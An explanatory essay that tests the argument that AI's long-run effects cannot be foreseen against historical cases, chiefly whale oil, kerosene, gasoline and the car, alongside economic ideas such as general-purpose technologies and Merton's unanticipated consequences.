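# Historical technology analogies and the predictability of AI's long-run effects

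## The argument from past technologies and the ideas it uses

Kerosene is a lamp fuel made from petroleum. From the late 1850s it replaced whale oil and other lamp fuels, and the firms that sold it built an industry of wells, pipelines and refineries. The same industry later supplied gasoline for cars, and burning its products is now one of the main causes of climate change, though nobody selling lamp fuel in 1860 intended either outcome.

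People who doubt that anyone can plan for the long-run effects of artificial intelligence often reason from cases like this one. If a cheaper way to light a room could lead, through later inventions, to motorways and a warmer climate, then AI, which has far more uses than lamp oil, will presumably lead to things that nobody can name today, and plans made now would be for the wrong things. The economist Tyler Cowen made this argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen writes that no one at the start of printing, or of the fossil fuel era, had much idea of the changes to come, and that no one is better placed with AI. Cowen thinks short-term prediction is possible, though imperfect, but recommends "radical agnosticism" about anything further off, which means treating every specific scenario, including catastrophe,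 as pretty unlikely. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of the AI company Mechanize, made a similar argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025.

The argument combines several claims, and historical evidence for one may not support another. Distinguishing them requires some terms from economics and sociology.

### General-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology is a technology used across most of the economy that keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. The definition goes back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which is awkward now that the same letters name a family of AI models.)

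The first two properties are wide use and continuing improvement. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call the third innovational complementarity. For example, a better computer chip makes it worthwhile for a carmaker or a hearing-aid company to redesign its products around the chip. Those new products raise the demand for chips, and the extra sales pay for the next improvement in the chip. Most of the inventing therefore happens outside the industry that makes the core technology.

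This third property hides the downstream effects, meaning the consequences that arise through later inventions, prices, habits or institutions rather than from the technology's first use. The Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg uses the laser as an example in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, a 1996 conference paper. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to communications. Their view was reasonable at the time, because a laser is of little use to a telephone company without glass fibre to carry the light, and fibre good enough to carry calls did not yet exist. Once it did, the two together transformed the telephone business. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at a time, while the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, carried 40,000. To predict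 this, the lawyers would have had to foresee a second technology and its combination with the laser.

Older cases follow the same pattern. In a 1994 talk, Rosenberg pointed out that the steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines, and that people first thought of railways as feeders for the canals (Stanford University News Service, *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*). Other industries took many years to turn the mine pump into something that could drive a factory or a train.

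Foresight runs out quickly along such a chain. Suppose an effect depends on four later developments, and an unusually good observer gives each of them an even chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The whole chain then has one chance in sixteen, and the observer still has to think of it. But if many different chains lead to roughly the same result, an observer can expect the result without knowing which chain will produce it. For example, "people will find many more uses for a cheap liquid fuel" is a much safer prediction than "people will build suburbs around the private car".

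Economists place AI in this class by checking it against the three properties, and they tend to be cautious. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, dates the change to the arrival of large pre-trained models. Before them, a hospital that wanted software to predict pneumonia would train a model on its own cases, and the model might fail at a nearby hospital. A pre-trained language model can do many jobs it wasn't specifically trained to do.

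Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest recent check of whether AI is widely used, improving and leading to further invention, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. Their figures for use depend heavily on the survey. A representative US Census Bureau survey found about 17 per cent of firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey, whose sample leans towards large corporations, had reported 88 per cent a few months earlier. Gallup found that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily. As evidence of improvement, the paper compares a graphics processor that cost $349 in 2007 and performed 0.3 trillion operations a second with one that cost $299 in 2024 and performed 15.1 trillion, about fifty times as many. Its examples of further invention are coding agents, robot control, tools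 for running production lines, and ChatGPT itself, which it counts as an invention built on the underlying model.

Baily and colleagues call all this "suggestive", and Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) also tentatively answer yes in their OECD paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*. The evidence on the third property seems the thinnest. Many of the listed inventions are software closely tied to the models, while the analogy with steam depends on inventions much further removed from them, in industries that have only begun to adopt AI. But someone assessing the steam engine when it was still a mine pump would have faced the same lack of evidence.

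Kerosene itself probably doesn't count as a general-purpose technology. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such technologies with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth until everyone had one and left output per hour permanently higher. Kerosene, as a lamp fuel, looks similar. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) lists the usual examples of general-purpose technologies as the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet. Kerosene was a fairly narrow product that helped to start an industry, which then supplied fuel for one of these, the internal combustion engine. Its history illustrates how long a chain of effects can get, but it is a weaker direct comparison with AI than steam or electricity.

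### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

An effect is unforeseen if nobody relevant predicted it, where the relevant people are those who could have acted on the prediction or advised those who could. It is unforeseeable if the evidence of the time could not have supported the prediction. Rain that spoils a picnic is unforeseen if nobody in the family looked at that morning's forecast. If the family fixed the date a year ahead, rain on that particular afternoon was unforeseeable, because no evidence available a year earlier could have told them. (Unintended is a different word again. Drivers do not intend exhaust fumes, but they know about them.)

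Writers on technology easily slide from calling an effect unforeseen to calling it unforeseeable. Moosavi (2017), in *Grand Technologies for Grand Energy Challenges*, a paper about solar power, says that when people began to light their homes with whale oil no one could think of whales becoming scarce, and that no one could imagine what Edison's electric light would lead to. To show that no one could have foreseen these effects, a historian would have to find out what whalers and engineers knew at the time, and whether that knowledge gave any sign of what was coming. If old newspapers don't mention an effect, that shows at most that it was unforeseen, since someone may have predicted it in a letter or a patent application. In the laser case, someone at Bell Labs had asked for the patent.

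The sociologist Robert K. Merton sorted out the reasons for such failures in a 1936 essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Merton gave five:

- Ignorance: people act on incomplete knowledge, often because they cannot wait for more.
- Error: they misjudge the situation, for instance by assuming that what worked before will work again.
- Immediate interest: they want the first result so much that they do not consider the later ones.
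- Basic values: they feel bound to act in a certain way whatever follows. Merton's example is the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which produced wealth and so wore away the austerity behind it.
- Self-defeating prediction: a public forecast changes what people do and so prevents its own fulfilment. Merton thought that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had helped to spread trade unions, which then slowed the process that Marx predicted.

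An effect is unforeseeable only if people missed it through ignorance that no reasonable amount of inquiry would have cured. Where the cause was error, interest or values, somebody could have foreseen the effect but did not, or foresaw it and did not care. The fifth cause makes forecasts harder to assess, because a warning that people heed looks afterwards like a bad forecast.

Even so, there is good reason to think that incurable ignorance is common. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* points out that many inventions work before anyone understands why. People who do not understand an invention are poorly placed to predict its side effects. Builders valued asbestos for a long time before anyone recognised it as toxic. Rosenberg goes further, saying that "ignorance" describes the position with the laser and the computer better than "uncertainty", because decision-makers lacked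 even slightly informative probabilities.

### Capability forecasts and effect forecasts

A capability forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do, or at what cost. An effect forecast predicts how the technology will affect society, including jobs, cities, war or the climate. For example, "next year's phones will run for three days on one charge" is a capability forecast, and "people will sleep less because their phones never run out" is an effect forecast. The first forecast could be right and the second wrong if phones gained that battery life but people slept as much as before.

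Rosenberg complains that writers on innovation focus on the question "Will it work?" and neglect what happens once the answer is yes. Forecasts have failed on both questions. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines impractical for aircraft because a turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds for each horsepower it delivered. Within a year the British were running one that weighed four-tenths of a pound per horsepower. The committee had badly misjudged the technology's capability. With the laser, the lawyers had no reason to doubt that the device worked, but they misjudged its use.

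The early computer shows how a mistake about a technology's capabilities can lead to a mistake about its effects. Rosenberg reports that before 1950 the prevailing view was that a handful of computers would meet world demand. That may have been about right for the machines of the day. The ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, had 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long. The forecast was wrong because people did not expect computers to become so much smaller, cheaper and faster. A forecast of a technology's effects nearly always assumes something about its future capabilities, and an error in that assumption is enough to make the forecast wrong.

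### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument from past technologies looks like this:

1. The people of the time did not foresee the largest long-run effects of earlier general-purpose technologies.
2. They could not have foreseen them.
3. AI is like those technologies in the relevant respects.
4. Planning for the long run requires foreseeing particular effects.

Therefore nobody can plan AI's long-run effects.

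Historical cases bear most directly on the first two premises. The first can be checked against records of who predicted what, and when. The second is harder to check because it concerns what the evidence of the time would have supported, so a lucky guess does not refute it. Rosenberg's examples support the first premise well, but Rosenberg describes them as anecdotal, and they include only failures, so they cannot show how often people fail. Measuring that requires forecasts that were written down in advance and later scored, including both hits and misses. Such records exist mostly for capability forecasts over fairly short horizons (the time between making a forecast and the date it is about), whereas the argument concerns effects over long ones.

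The third premise depends on which respects are relevant. Presumably they are the ones that kept earlier observers from foreseeing long-run effects, such as a crude starting point, complementary inventions that did not yet exist, and a technology that worked before anyone understood it. The last applies strongly to AI. Dhar notes that researchers do not know how large neural networks organise what they have learned. But AI also differs from earlier technologies. Baily and colleagues think that generative AI may also be an "invention in the method of invention", something that makes research itself more productive, as the microscope did. If so, complementary inventions could come much faster than they did after steam, and a twenty-year forecast about AI would have to account for more of them. On the other hand, people have studied AI's long-run effects from early on. In *A Survey of the Potential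 Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) could already review a literature on what AI might do to science, war, political power, shared knowledge and human values over a century or more. The premise also requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to make predictions about a new one, and general-purpose technologies are only one candidate.

The fourth premise gets the least attention, although the conclusion depends on it as much as on the others. Clarke and Whittlestone give a reason to accept it, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Governing a technology well tends to require anticipating its impacts before they become difficult or impossible to change, but they are hardest to anticipate early on. The dilemma matters most where there is a danger of lock-in, when an arrangement becomes very difficult or impossible to change, because it may then be too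 late to adapt. Their example of lock-in is a totalitarian regime that AI makes robust enough to last for an extremely long time.

One objection to the premise is that people can plan for what they cannot predict. A family planning a picnic for next year cannot foresee the weather, but can book somewhere with a roof. Rosenberg himself responds to ignorance by asking which incentives, institutions and policies would resolve the uncertainties sooner. Despite his agnosticism, Cowen supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. Whether such measures count as long-run planning depends partly on how the term is defined. The most useful cases for finding out whether they work are those in which somebody foresaw an effect early enough for others to act.

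## Whale oil, kerosene and what happened to the whales

American whaling was already declining when petroleum arrived. The number of ships in the fleet peaked at 736 in 1846, and total tonnage peaked in 1858, a year before the first Pennsylvania oil well. By the time petroleum reached the market, only the wealthy still lit their homes with whale oil, according to The New Republic. Several other fuels were already replacing whale oil in lamps, and kerosene completed the process. Whalers then found new customers and new ships, and in the next century they killed far more whales than the sailing fleet ever had.

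### Lamp fuels before petroleum

The name "whale oil" covers two products. Sperm oil came from sperm whales, gave a bright light without a bad smell, and stayed liquid in the cold. Ordinary whale oil came from the blubber of baleen whales, whose baleen (the plates they use to filter food) was also sold to corset makers. This oil burned less brightly, stank, and usually cost less than half as much as sperm oil.

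Charles Scammon, a whaling captain, printed average prices for both oils in an 1874 book. A history blog has copied them in posts that each cover one year, from *Average prizes of oil and bone from whales in 1846* (2025) to *Average prizes of oil and bone from whales in 1865* (2025), with others for 1850, 1855, 1859 and 1862.

| Year | Sperm oil, dollars a gallon | Whale oil, dollars a gallon |
|---|---|---|
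| 1846 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 1850 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| 1855 | 1.77 | 0.71 |
| 1859 | 1.36 | 0.46 |
| 1862 | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| 1865 | 2.25 | 1.45 |

Americans were burning less sperm oil in their lamps well before 1859, mainly because factories wanted it. Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *Product Markets*, a chapter of their economic history of American whaling, quote Thomas Jefferson's remark of 1788 that most whale oil was used for lighting houses and cities. As the country industrialised, mill owners bought more and more sperm oil to lubricate their machines. The amount reaching American buyers fell from about 3.5 million gallons a year in the early 1840s to 1.1 million in the late 1850s. By then, New England's cotton mills alone needed about 1.4 million gallons of lubricant of all kinds a year. Davis and colleagues conclude that after 1845 very little sperm oil was left for lighting.

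Most people burned fuels other than whale oil. Lard oil was cheap and smelly. Camphene, a mixture of turpentine and alcohol, was bright and cheap but caught fire easily. Towns piped gas made from coal to street lamps, and in the 1850s refiners began to sell coal oil, the original kerosene. PBS NewsHour's *The "Whale Oil Myth"* (2008) prints a price list by Bill Kovarik, a professor of communication who has studied the history of fuels. On that list, camphene and coal oil cost 50 cents a gallon, lard oil 90 cents, and whale oil between $1.30 and $2.50.

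The last figure roughly fits sperm oil, but Scammon's 1850 price for ordinary whale oil was 49 cents, about the same as camphene. In *Whale Oil*, a University of Michigan case study, Lewis (2026) cites PBS NewsHour for the claim that whale oil carried a federal tax of $1.30 to $2.50 a gallon by 1850. Kovarik lists those numbers as prices, so there is no reason to think such a tax existed.

Historians disagree about why whaling declined before petroleum arrived. One explanation is that whalers ran short of whales. *Spatial and Seasonal Distribution of American Whaling and Whales* describes how the American fleet depleted one population after another, greatly reducing the right whales of the North Pacific and of New Zealand within a decade. Gernot Wagner, in *Whale blubber and horse manure*, adds that whale oil production began to fall while the fleet was still growing, about ten years before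 it reached its full size.

The other explanation is that buyers switched to alternatives. Messinger and Trembath argue this in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, an essay for the Breakthrough Journal, whose publisher favours technological solutions to environmental problems. They point out that in 1846 the United States cut its duty on British coal by 75 per cent, which made coal gas much cheaper, and that the whale catch started to fall at about the same time. They also argue that the number of sperm whales had declined only modestly.

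Scammon's prices suggest that both explanations are partly right. The price of sperm oil doubled between 1846 and 1855. A simple loss of interest among customers should have lowered it, so the rise looks more like scarcity, helped by demand from the mills. The price then fell by almost a quarter between 1855 and 1859, as coal oil spread but before Pennsylvania kerosene was on sale.

### The Pennsylvania well, the war and the alcohol tax

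Abraham Gesner, a Canadian geologist, announced kerosene in 1846, but refiners at first made it from coal. On 27 August 1859 Edwin Drake struck petroleum at Titusville, Pennsylvania. His investors already knew from a Yale professor that they could refine it into kerosene, according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society. Refiners set up simple stills, the smallest holding 40 gallons, and sold the kerosene for about 50 cents a gallon, the same price as camphene. Dealers and customers were already used to liquid lamp fuels, so refiners did not need to create a market.

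Kerosene's main competitor was therefore camphene, and the Civil War of 1861 to 1865 removed it. The war cut off the southern pine forests that supplied turpentine. Congress also began to tax distilled spirits in 1862 to pay for the fighting, and made no exception for alcohol burned in lamps. Kovarik writes that the tax was $2 a gallon from the start. The economist David Wells, who had chaired a federal commission on the tax, writes in *Internal-Revenue Tax Distilled Spirits, Malt Liquors, and Tobacco* that it rose in steps, from 20 cents at first to 60 cents in March 1864, $1.50 in July 1864 and $2 in January 1865.

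Even the first rate was high relative to the price of lamp fuel. Congress charged it per "proof gallon", which is half alcohol, so the tax on a gallon of pure alcohol was 40 cents. Camphene had sold for 50 cents a gallon, and the tax on kerosene was 10 cents a gallon. By the end of the war, alcohol was no longer used as a lamp fuel.

Kovarik concludes that government policy, more than the market, changed what Americans burned. Lester Lave, the economist who argued the other side at PBS NewsHour, sees no sign of a subsidy and thinks the scarcity of whales explains the change. An article in the magazine Financial History (2021) takes a position between them, arguing that kerosene was bound to win because it cost so little to pump and refine, and that Congress never meant the alcohol tax to favour what was then a tiny industry. Later events don't settle the question, because when Congress cut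 the tax to 50 cents in 1868, it still added a dollar to a gallon of pure alcohol, and kerosene had already taken over the market.

The size of the camphene trade is also in doubt. Kovarik puts it well above 90 million gallons a year and perhaps close to 200 million, while whale oil peaked at 18 million in 1845. Ninety million gallons at 50 cents would have been worth $45 million. Yet Davis and colleagues value the whole output of the American whale fishery in 1860 at $7.7 million, and Messinger and Trembath put plant-based fuels such as camphene at only about a tenth of the lighting and lubricant market. Wells's figures also cast doubt on the larger estimates. In the year to June 1864, northern distillers paid tax on 85 million gallons of spirits for all purposes, including drink, even though they were working as hard as they could to beat a tax rise. Camphene was a serious rival to kerosene,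 but probably a smaller one than Kovarik believes.

The war damaged whaling more directly. Owners kept ships in port for fear of Confederate raiders, which captured or burned 46 whaling ships. The Union navy bought another 40 old ones and sank most of them to block southern harbours. The fleet shrank from 167,000 tons in 1860 to 105,000 in 1866, and in 1871 Arctic ice trapped and destroyed 33 more ships. The remaining whalers increasingly hunted for baleen. Early whalers had often thrown it overboard, but by the end of the century it was worth more than the oil. New Bedford, the largest whaling port, sent out its last whaling ship in 1927.

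### The claim that petroleum saved the whales

People almost immediately credited petroleum with rescuing the whales. In 1861 Vanity Fair, a New York humour magazine, printed a cartoon of sperm whales holding a ball to celebrate the Pennsylvania oil wells. One banner reads "We wail no more for our blubber". In 1938 the historian Louis Stotz wrote that the discovery of petroleum had given "life to the few remaining whales", and the economist William Nordhaus later quoted him in a well-known study of the price of light.

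The story became popular because it supports several views about energy. According to PBS NewsHour, the banker Walter Wriston told it to show that governments need not interfere in energy markets, and the environmentalist Amory Lovins told it to show that a country can change its fuels quickly. In *Who really saved the whales?*, Slow Boring's writer admits repeating the cartoon's message for years, then rejecting it after reading more about whaling.

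The sociologist Richard York disputes this story in "Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales" (2017), which the environmental website Resilience summarises at length. His main evidence is the number of whales killed. Crews on sailing ships killed about 300,000 sperm whales worldwide between 1712 and 1899. Industrial whalers killed about another 300,000 between 1900 and 1962, and about 300,000 more in the next ten years.

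Robert Rocha, Phillip Clapham and Yulia Ivashchenko compiled the first complete count of whaling catches in the twentieth century, which Clapham announced in *New paper on global whaling totals*. They estimate that whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999, including 874,068 fin whales and 761,523 sperm whales. More than two million of these whales died in the Southern Hemisphere. The worst periods were 1925 to 1939 in the south and 1946 to 1975 in both hemispheres. The count includes 178,811 kills by Soviet crews that their government concealed.

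Whalers moved from one species to the next as each became scarce. In the 1930–31 season they killed nearly 30,000 blue whales, according to Chris Smaje's *Why Oil Didn't Save the Whales* (2020). *Whaling statistics* for 1959 and 1969 give later catches. Governments reported these numbers at the time, so they leave out the catch that the Soviet Union hid.

| Species | Reported world catch, 1958–59 | Reported world catch, 1968–69 |
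|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1,442 | 0 |
| Fin | 30,942 | 5,320 |
| Humpback | 5,055 | 5 |
| Sei | 5,539 | 11,980 |
| Sperm | 21,298 | 24,142 |
| Others | 213 | 288 |
| Total | 64,489 | 41,735 |

York attributes the increase to machines that fossil fuels made possible. Blue and fin whales had been safe from sailing crews because they swim too fast for rowing boats. In 1868 Norwegian whalers began hunting them from powered vessels with explosive harpoons, and by 1904 whalers were using the method in the Antarctic. Factory ships later allowed crews to process whales far from any port. York notes that these ships depended on fuel to run, to freeze the meat and to treat the oil before it went rancid. An observer in 1938 estimated that one factory ship could take more whales in a season than the entire American fleet of 1846.

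The industry also found new customers. Chemists learned to harden liquid oils by adding hydrogen, which made whale oil usable in margarine. Other buyers made it into soap and nitroglycerine for explosives. Between 1932 and 1936 whale oil made up 37 per cent of British margarine and 13 per cent of soap, and in 1938 the British government classed it as essential to national defence. York argues that companies adopt technologies to make money, so a substitute for one use of a resource does not stop them from selling the resource for another.

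His evidence refutes the idea that kerosene ended the danger to whales. It is weaker as evidence that kerosene caused the later slaughter. The early powered whalers burned coal, and steam engines and explosive harpoons did not depend on the oil industry. Diesel engines did, and they made the hunt more efficient. But without petroleum, steamships would probably still have killed blue whales in the Antarctic. The twentieth-century catch is better described as an effect of industrialisation, to which the lamp-oil business contributed.

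### Substitutes, campaigns and the moratorium

Messinger and Trembath wrote their essay in reply to York and to Ed Conway, the economics editor of Sky News, who had made a similar case in *Kerosene did not save the sperm whale* (2024). They concede that whalers killed many more whales in the twentieth century and that fossil fuels made this possible, but they argue that fossil fuels saved the whales twice.

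In the nineteenth century, coal gas, coal oil and then petroleum kerosene, along with lard oil and plant oils, replaced whale oil, and the whale catch fell for decades. A different industry later hunted whales for different products, but Messinger and Trembath think it unfair to dismiss the earlier decline for that reason.

The second was in the 1970s, and here Messinger and Trembath disagree with Conway about the order of events. Conway holds that governments banned whaling first, which forced manufacturers to find replacements. As evidence, Conway cites a sharp rise in the 1970s in research on esters, the class of chemicals that includes sperm oil's main components. Messinger and Trembath reply that the International Whaling Commission, which governments founded in 1946 to regulate whaling, failed for decades, and that effective rules came only once industry had alternatives.

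Their best evidence comes from lubricant makers. Sperm oil had become a valuable additive in oils for engines and gears working under high pressure. In 1939 Herschel Smith of Gulf Oil patented both sulphur-treated sperm oil and synthetic versions of it. At a meeting of the lubricating grease industry in 1971, two specialists reported that replacements matched sperm oil in performance and price. A third, more cautious opinion was that few replacements had all of its qualities. In 1972 a chemist at Chevron wrote that replacing sperm oil was more an economic problem than a chemical one. Congress passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act a month later and the Endangered Species Act in 1973.

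This shows that workable substitutes existed before those two laws, but not that they came before any legal pressure to find them. The American government had put the sperm whale on its endangered list in December 1970, which restricted imports of the oil, so the chemists who met in 1971 already had a legal reason to look for alternatives. Companies can also prepare for a ban they expect. York found that whalers also responded to the prospect of limits, but because they had money tied up in their ships, they caught as many whales as possible before the rules took effect.

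Smaje objects that substitutes for almost every whale product existed long before whaling stopped, so having a substitute cannot have been enough to end it. Messinger and Trembath would answer that the early substitutes were not good or cheap enough, and they have evidence of this for high-pressure lubricants. Smaje's objection is stronger for margarine and soap, which manufacturers could make from plant oils.

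Meanwhile, public opinion was changing. Lewis describes how an album of humpback whale songs, released in 1970, became a bestseller and drew attention to the whales' decline. In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. From 1975 Greenpeace sent boats to confront Soviet whalers in the North Pacific, and news programmes showed harpoons passing close to the protesters. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 for a moratorium, which took effect in 1986.

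Several whaling countries objected, and the hunt did not stop at once. Japanese and Soviet ships took almost 5,000 minke whales in the 1985–86 Antarctic season, according to the International Whaling Commission. Norway, Iceland and Japan continued to hunt on a smaller scale afterwards. But large-scale commercial whaling ended, and the commission has recorded no blue whale catch since.

No one has measured how much each cause contributed. By 1982 whales were scarce, the remaining industry was small, its customers had alternatives, and voters in many countries wanted the killing to stop. Because substitutes were available, countries that had given up whaling lost little economically from the ban. But that doesn't explain why they voted for it, and campaigners deserve much of the credit for those votes.

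### What someone could have known in 1860

An attentive newspaper reader in 1860 could have predicted that whale oil would disappear from lamps. Jefferson had warned in the 1780s that plant oils were a "powerful competitor". A book extract on the history website Bunk quotes a New York Tribune correspondent who watched money and ships' officers from New Bedford and Nantucket arrive in the Pennsylvania oil fields during the first oil boom. The correspondent concluded that petroleum "must eventually injure whaling oildom very much". That correctly forecast an effect of petroleum over a fairly short horizon, and the whaling investors who moved their money into oil evidently agreed.

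The return of whaling on a larger scale was harder to predict, but not impossible. Everyone in the trade knew that whalers moved to new waters and new species when the old ones gave out, and that the oceans held large numbers of blue and fin whales, which whalers left alone only because they couldn't catch them. British owners had begun to put steam engines into whaling ships in the late 1850s. Someone who combined these facts could have predicted that faster ships would open up a new hunt, and the Norwegians proved it only eight years later.

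Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* (1851) has a chapter on whether whales would die out. The narrator decides that they will survive, partly because baleen whales can always retreat to the polar ice, where no one can follow. That was reasonable for a writer who had served on a sailing ship, but it wrongly assumed that whalers' equipment would not change. People before 1950 made a similar mistake when they underestimated the market for computers because they pictured the machines of their own day.

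Nobody in 1860 could have predicted that margarine would become a reason to kill whales, since its inventor did not patent it until 1869 and the process for hardening oils came about thirty years after that. A forecaster could have predicted only, more vaguely, that people would find new uses for a cheap fat. The public campaigns of the 1970s were even less predictable, because they depended on a change in how people felt about whales.

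A good forecast would probably not have helped the whales. No authority in 1860 could limit hunting on the high seas, and few people wanted one. By 1946 governments had detailed catch figures, evidence that several species were depleted, and a commission to act on this information, but the annual catch still went up.

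## From kerosene to gasoline, cars and climate change

Refiners could not make kerosene for lamps without also making gasoline, for which they had little use at first. Then electric lamps began to compete with kerosene, and cars created a huge demand for gasoline. Builders laid out suburbs for people with cars, and carbon dioxide from the fuel built up in the air and warmed the climate. Nobody in 1859 could have predicted this whole sequence, but by the 1970s scientists inside and outside the oil industry were forecasting the warming with fair accuracy.

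### Gasoline before the car

Crude oil is a mixture of liquids that boil at different temperatures. When refiners heat it, gasoline boils off first, then kerosene, then the heavier oils. Refiners before 1914 had little control over the proportions. Williamson, Andreano and Menezes (1966) report in *The American Petroleum Industry* that output of gasoline and naphtha (a similar light liquid) grew from 133,000 barrels in 1865 to nearly 35 million in 1914, mainly because refiners were making more kerosene for lamps.

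According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *History of gasoline*, Drake threw his gasoline away, and gasoline was recognized as a valuable fuel in 1892. But *How Gasoline Has Changed* (1993), an engineering paper, dates the start of gasoline's commercial development to 1863 or earlier. Dealers used it to adulterate kerosene, and other buyers used it as a solvent and cleaning fluid. It later lit shops, factories and streets, and by 1897 some people were using it in stoves and stationary engines, according to the Petroleum History Institute's *Early Gasoline Measuring*.

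New York wholesale prices, which Williamson and colleagues collected, show how its value changed.

| Years | Gasoline and naphtha, cents a gallon | Kerosene, cents a gallon |
|---|---|---|
| 1885–89 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 1890–94 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| 1895–99 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 1900–04 | 14.0 (1904 only) | 9.4 |
| 1905–09 | 13.4 (1909 only) | 9.1 |
| 1910–14 | 16.4 | 8.1 |

Gasoline already cost about as much as kerosene in the early 1890s, when America had almost no cars. A refiner in the 1860s could reasonably have expected someone to find a use for a cheap liquid that burned so well. Predicting the car would have been much harder, since Karl Benz did not patent his gasoline car until 1886.

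### Electric light and the demand for oil

Thomas Edison announced his light bulb in 1879. In the usual account, electric light then replaced kerosene lamps and the car saved the oil industry. *Burton, Houdry, and Oil Refining* (2002), for example, argues that refining would have declined without the car. The danger looked serious because kerosene for lamps made up four-fifths of refiners' sales in the 1880s.

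The sales figures make a decline seem less likely. American refiners sold just under a million barrels of kerosene in 1865 and 46.5 million in 1914. By then they were exporting well over half of it, and electricity competed with kerosene mainly in towns. Only 3 per cent of American farms had electricity in 1925, according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society.

Oil companies had found another large market in fuel oil. Americans burned about 12 million barrels of fuel oil and crude in 1899 and 155 million in 1914, according to Williamson and colleagues. Without the car, the oil industry would probably have grown more slowly and sold mostly to factories, railways and ships.

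According to Cleveland Historical's *John D. Rockefeller ready for an auto ride*, gasoline sales passed kerosene sales in 1911. That is plausible for the American market, but with exports included, kerosene was still ahead in 1914.

At least some people saw the threat from electric light early. Shares in gas companies fell sharply in 1878, when Edison said he had solved the problem of electric lighting. Investors expected electric light to compete with gas in towns, as it later did.

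### Steam, electric and gasoline cars

Americans bought 4,192 cars in 1900 and 356,000 in 1912 (Morris, 2007, *From Horse Power to Horsepower*). Steam powered 1,681 of the cars bought in 1900, electricity 1,575 and gasoline only 936.

Each type had serious drawbacks. Electric cars were quiet and easy to start, but their heavy batteries gave them a short range, and few places outside cities had the electricity to recharge them. Steam cars were powerful, but drivers had to wait for the boiler to heat up and stop often for water. Gasoline cars were noisy, and drivers had to start them with a hand crank until electric starters arrived in 1912. By then Ford's Model T, on sale since 1908, had made gasoline cars much cheaper than most electric cars.

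An observer in 1900 had no strong reason to expect gasoline cars to win out over steam or electric ones. But which type won probably mattered less for the climate than it seems to, because steam cars burned kerosene or gasoline to heat their boilers, and most power stations that could have charged electric cars burned coal. Carbon dioxide emissions would have differed, but someone who predicted only that cars would depend on fossil fuels would have been right in each case.

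Gasoline cars also needed more fuel than ordinary refining could provide, since only about a fifth of crude oil became gasoline. By 1909 William Burton, a chemist and manager at Standard Oil, had his staff working on the problem. They heated heavy oil under about five times atmospheric pressure until its long molecules broke into shorter ones, a process called cracking. This roughly doubled the amount of gasoline they could get from crude oil.

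The company's directors in New York refused to pay for full-scale equipment. One reportedly complained that Burton wanted to "blow the whole state of Indiana into Lake Michigan". In 1911 the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil because of its near-monopoly, and the newly independent Indiana company backed the project. Burton filed for a patent the next year.

No forecaster could have predicted that an antitrust ruling would help supply cars with gasoline. But chemists had long known that heat and pressure break up heavy oil, so someone else would probably have developed a similar process for making gasoline from it once gasoline became expensive enough.

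### The horse manure problem

Cars helped to remove the serious harm that horses did in cities. New York and Brooklyn had between 150,000 and 175,000 horses in 1880, according to Morris, and each horse produced 15 to 30 pounds of manure a day. Farmers had once paid for it as fertiliser, but by the end of the century there was so much that stable owners had to pay to have it taken away. Heaps on vacant lots in New York sometimes reached 40 or even 60 feet. Flies bred in the manure and spread typhoid and other diseases. Horses and horse-drawn vehicles also killed 200 people in New York in 1900, a death rate about 75 per cent higher than the rate from cars in 2003.

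Other changes were already reducing the problem. In the 1890s George Waring reorganised New York's street cleaning with great success, and other cities copied his methods. Electric streetcars replaced horses as the main form of public transport. New York had 128,000 horses in 1910, according to the NYC Municipal Archives, which is fewer than Morris's estimate for 1880, but cars did not outnumber horses in the city's traffic until 1912. The number of horses fell to 56,000 by 1920 as cars and trucks replaced them.

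The best-known part of the story is a forecast that nobody seems to have made. Morris reports that in 1894 the Times of London predicted nine feet of manure in every street by 1950. But Bardi (2018), in *The Impossible Battle against Fake News*, points out that Rose Wild, a journalist at the paper, found it had never printed this. The Attic of Gallimaufry's *Crisis of 1894* (2020), a page on a personal website, traces the quotation to a 2004 article by the historian Stephen Davies, who gave no exact reference. Jefferson (2024), in *Horse Manure Fake News*, a little more cautiously calls that article the earliest mention on the internet.

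A second supposed forecast was that manure would reach third-storey windows in Manhattan by 1930. Morris and *Whale blubber and horse manure* both repeat it without naming the forecaster. They also describe an international planning conference in New York in 1898 that gave up after three of its ten days because nobody could solve the manure problem. Jefferson finds no evidence for this. The Attic of Gallimaufry accepts that a planning meeting probably took place, but finds no minutes and no sign of panic. Utrecht University's *The Great Manure Crisis*, written for a course about the future, still presents the Times forecast as fact.

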